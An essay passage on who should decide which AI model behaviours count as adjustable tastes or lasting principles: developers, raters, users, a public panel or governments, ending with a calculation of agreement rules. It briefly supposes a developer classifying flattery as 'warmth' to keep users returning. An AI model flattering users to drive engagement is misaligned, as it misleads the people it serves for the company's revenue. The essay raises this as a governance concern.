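Developers have the best practical claim to decide. They hold the data, see failures across millions of conversations and can test how a new classification affects a model. But they also profit from some tastes. If flattery brings users back, a company has a reason to call it warmth and classify it as an adjustable taste. In its Model Spec, OpenAI commits to optimising answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time on the site. Outsiders can hold the company to that commitment while it remains in the text, and because the text is public, they will notice if OpenAI removes it.

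Unlike developers, raters know why they chose an answer. But a thousand raters are a small and unusual sample of the people a model affects. They judge single answers without seeing the consequences, and they can't report errors they missed. A developer can ask each rater for the reason behind a choice, then have somebody else decide which reasons reflect lasting principles.

Users should usually decide matters that affect only them, such as whether answers use bullet points, because nobody else is better placed to know what they like. But a manager who wants to avoid hiring women is also a user, and the people harmed by the answer aren't in the conversation. Limiting users' authority to their own interests would rule out the manager's request. Many users never open a settings menu, however, so whoever sets the defaults still decides for them.

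An independent public body, such as a standards agency or a citizens' panel, would have no revenue to protect. It could keep up with millions of labels because the classification applies to features, and the lists of features are short. Revel and colleagues used 19, and Movva and colleagues' method finds 32 in each dataset. A panel could go through either list in an afternoon and ask why privacy is classified as a spoiler. But it would need the power to demand the list, and probably some technical help to notice what is missing from it.

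That power would have to come from an elected government, which also has a better claim than any company to settle disputes about values. But a government could classify criticism of itself as harmful and have developers train models on that classification. It would be safer for legislators to regulate only the procedure, for example by requiring developers to publish their classifications and answer challenges to them. At present, governments may be relying on developers' own judgement. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to make its archives more accessible because the company claimed that Constitutional AI aligns them with values, though nobody had independently evaluated that claim.

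If all five groups share the decision, the outcome depends on how many must agree. Suppose a developer exempts a feature from fading if any one group calls it a principle, and each group independently mistakes 10% of tastes for principles. Then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of tastes would never fade. Requiring two groups to agree cuts this to 8%, but it would also leave out a principle that only one group recognises, such as screen-reader users' need for headings. A better rule would let any one group force a review, with published reasons, but require wider support for the exemption.
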